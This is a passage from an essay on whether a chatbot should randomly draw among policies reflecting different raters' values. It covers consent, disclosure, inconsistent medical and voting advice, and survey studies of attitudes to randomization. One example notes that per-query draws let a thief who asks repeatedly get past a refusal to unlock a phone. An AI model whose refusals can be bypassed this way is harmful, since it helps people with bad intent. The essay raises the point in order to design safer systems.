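Lack of consent is no more an objection to a draw than to the single policy that a provider normally gives everyone, because users agree to neither. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) makes this point about A/B tests. If nobody consented to version A or version B, assigning the versions at random takes away no more of people's autonomy than imposing one of them on everybody.

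Failing to disclose the draw is a more serious problem, because it lets people act on a false belief. People who get a confident answer will often assume that the system would tell anyone else the same thing. They may take the answer for the provider's considered judgment and see no need to look for another view.

Technology companies have a poor record of getting consent for experiments on users. According to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*, people in A/B tests on social media do not consent to them and rarely know about them. *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments* reports that a sizable part of the public seems unaware that researchers run such experiments, and that some people consistently want to be left out of them.

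Disclosing the random draw in the terms of service would do little for users who never read them. A short note beside the reply, with a link to the other answers, would tell users about the draw when it matters. Disclosure also lets users keep asking until they get the answer they want, but this does no harm if every possible answer is acceptable.

### Changing advice and lasting harm

Suppose a user asks the job-search question on Monday, gets A, and tells a trusted colleague. On Thursday the user asks what to do next and gets B. Because the chatbot has one name and one manner, it will seem to have changed its mind, and the user may search for a reason that doesn't exist. Hearing both sides from two human advisers can be useful, but the user then knows that the advice came from different people.

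Mixing two pieces of advice can also be worse than following either one. Suppose one policy recommends 10 ml of a medicine every eight hours and another recommends 5 ml every four hours. Each plan adds up to 30 ml a day, but a user who combines the 10 ml dose with the four-hour interval would take 60 ml.

Using one policy for a whole conversation prevents many of these problems. Remembering the draw for each user and topic prevents more of them, but then a user with an unlucky draw is stuck with it.

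An unlucky draw can also do lasting harm, and a fair mix across all queries doesn't compensate the person harmed. If an employer fires someone for following A, a draw of B the next day won't restore the job.

Fresh draws have an advantage when nobody knows which policy is harmful. Suppose one of three equally weighted policies gives advice that will turn out badly. If the provider draws once for everybody, there is a one-in-three chance that all users get the bad advice. With fresh draws, about a third of the answers will be bad, but the provider can compare how people fare under each policy and withdraw the bad one. This only works if the provider tracks results and the harm shows up in them.

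A person who makes the final decision can also reduce some of the effect of the random draw. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, ran an experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. For each applicant, admissions officers saw a score from one of two similarly accurate models, chosen at random. The models put more than 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet seeing the more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers also had essays, recommendation letters and their own experience to go on, whereas someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject may have only its answer.

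Lee and colleagues defend their design by arguing that no applicant got a score from a model known to be inferior. A provider can offer the same defence only if it has checked that no policy in the ensemble is known to be worse than the others for the kind of question being asked.

### What people think of leaving it to chance

No study in this group asked people about a chatbot that draws among policies with different values. The closest is the survey by Meyer, Kim and colleagues, who asked 358 US adults about equally good models that disagree about the same person. Each participant read about one of eight tasks, such as detecting tumours, choosing people for tax audits or upgrading airline passengers. They then made eight choices, each between two ways to settle the disagreement.

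Participants chose a human expert in 79.5% of the comparisons that offered one, and a random outcome in only 27.9%. Only automatically giving the person the worse outcome was about as unpopular. Participants also tended to dislike the usual practice of keeping one model and ignoring the other, although they usually preferred it to randomizing. Meyer, Kim and colleagues point out that someone who encounters the system only once would see little difference between keeping one model and randomizing. They don't know why participants disliked randomizing, but they suggest that people may expect machine learning to be able to find the best answer.

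People also dislike leaving decisions to chance when no machine is involved. Keren and Teigen gave Dutch students dilemmas with good arguments on both sides. Some students judged whether the arguments were equally strong, while others chose one of the two options or a coin toss.

| Dilemma | Judged the arguments equal | Chose the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Which of two accident victims gets the only intensive care unit | 59% | 17% |
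| The same, when asked what would be fair | 76% | 36% |
| Which of two patients gets a kidney | 53% | 26% |
| Which of two authors goes first on an article | 42% | 30% |
| Whether two friends go to a play or a concert | 42% | 52% |

The students rejected the coin mainly when lives were at stake. Acceptance also depended heavily on wording. In another experiment with the accident victims, 30% accepted "toss a coin", 67% accepted "use a random device" and 78% accepted giving both victims "an equal chance". The coin's average rating rose from 3.7 to 5.5 out of 10 when the doctor was related to one of the patients and so could be suspected of bias, which fits Stone's view that lotteries are useful for keeping out bad reasons.

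Keren and Teigen call the coin toss "inappropriate but fair", though their results only partly support calling it fair. Students most often ranked the coin as the fairest of several random methods, but only 36% chose it as the fairest way to decide between the accident victims.

A third group of studies concerns randomized tests. Meyer, Heck and colleagues ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wanted to reduce infections by giving doctors a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 to 5, participants rated printing it on the doctors' badges at 3.9 and putting it on posters at 4.4. They gave only 2.7 to an experiment that assigned patients to one or the other at random.

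Another of these studies comes closer to a per-query draw. In a walk-in clinic, some doctors prescribed one blood pressure drug and some prescribed another. Patients saw whichever doctor was free, so luck decided which drug they got even without an experiment. People still objected to experimenting, but the objection was about 30% smaller than in a similar study without this detail.

When Meyer, Heck and colleagues examined people's explanations in four of the studies, 18% of those who read about an experiment complained that patients hadn't consented or been told, compared with fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy for everyone. About 24% disliked the idea of experimenting on people, but at most about 6% criticized randomization itself. People may therefore object less to a draw that isn't an experiment, though they might still want to know about it.

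Researchers dispute the size of this effect. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, argue that people don't dislike an experiment more than they dislike the worse of the two things it compares. They report that the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they tested once they corrected a problem in the original analysis. Mazar and colleagues later reproduced the effect with the original method, but not in six modified versions. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, reply that the modified versions changed so many things at once that one can learn little from their results.

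These findings can help a provider predict whether users would trust a draw and which features would bother them, but they don't establish whether a draw is wrong. Replacing "toss a coin" with "an equal chance" raised support from 30% to 78%, so at least some answers reflect the wording more than a settled moral view. Participants also preferred human experts, whom a provider couldn't supply for every query.

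But a provider that uses a draw out of respect for people's views can't dismiss these attitudes, because people have views about procedures as well as answers. If most users and raters would reject a draw even after a proper explanation, that would count against using one on their behalf.

### Four queries

A fresh draw works well when someone asks for a poem about autumn. The policies differ in taste, users don't need to get the same poem as each other, and a user who dislikes the result can ask for another. The user may want the same policy to write all the verses of a longer poem, but then the provider only has to keep one policy for the conversation.

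Someone else asks whether their country should lower the voting age to 16. The draw would give each citizen one side of the argument, and many would mistake that side for the system's own conclusion. Two neighbours could find that the same chatbot had advised them to vote in opposite ways. A single reply can give everyone the main arguments on both sides, which serves people's claims to have their views heard better than a lottery does. The provider could still randomize which side comes first, because the order has to vary somehow and everyone would still see all the arguments.

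A fresh draw for every query is unacceptable when a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child. If the policies disagree, at least one may be wrong, and the raters behind it are not entitled to have a dangerous error repeated. Even if every policy recommends a safe plan, a parent who asks twice could combine two plans into an unsafe one. If experts accept more than one plan, the provider should choose one complete plan and use it consistently, or refer the parent to a pharmacist.

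The last person asks for help getting into a locked phone. Suppose policies with 80% of the weight refuse, because the phone might be stolen, and the rest help. An honest owner who asks once will probably be refused, while a thief who asks ten times will probably get help. A fresh draw for every query favors people who keep asking over people with a good reason to ask, so the refusal rules have to apply before the draw. The draw can still settle disagreements about tone or style.

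### Conditions for an acceptable draw

The objections and the four queries suggest several conditions:

1. The policies should differ in taste or in reasonable values, not about facts.
2. Each policy should meet the same standard of safety and accuracy on its own, however close it is to the majority's view, and all should follow the same refusal rules.
3. No single reply should be able to serve users about as well. If a compromise or a balanced answer would do, the provider has no good reason to treat like cases differently.
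4. Users should know about the draw when they read the answer, and be able to see what the other policies would have said.
5. One policy should handle the whole conversation. If a task continues across several conversations, such as a course of treatment or a negotiation with an employer, the same policy should handle all of them.
6. Users should be able to pick a policy themselves, or switch to a fixed default.
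7. A bad draw should be easy to correct. The provider should record which policy gave each answer, so that it can warn the people affected if a policy turns out to be harmful.

Those records would also let outsiders check the system. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could measure the differences between asylum officials only because government agencies had kept data on each official's decisions.

Letting users choose a policy weakens the guarantee to raters. If 60% of users pick their own policy, the draw assigns a view with a weight of 35% to only 14% of all queries, plus those from users who select it. This matters little for a poem, because other people have little claim to decide what the user reads. It matters more when an answer affects the public, but most such questions already fail the third condition, since a chatbot can usually give everyone the arguments on each side.
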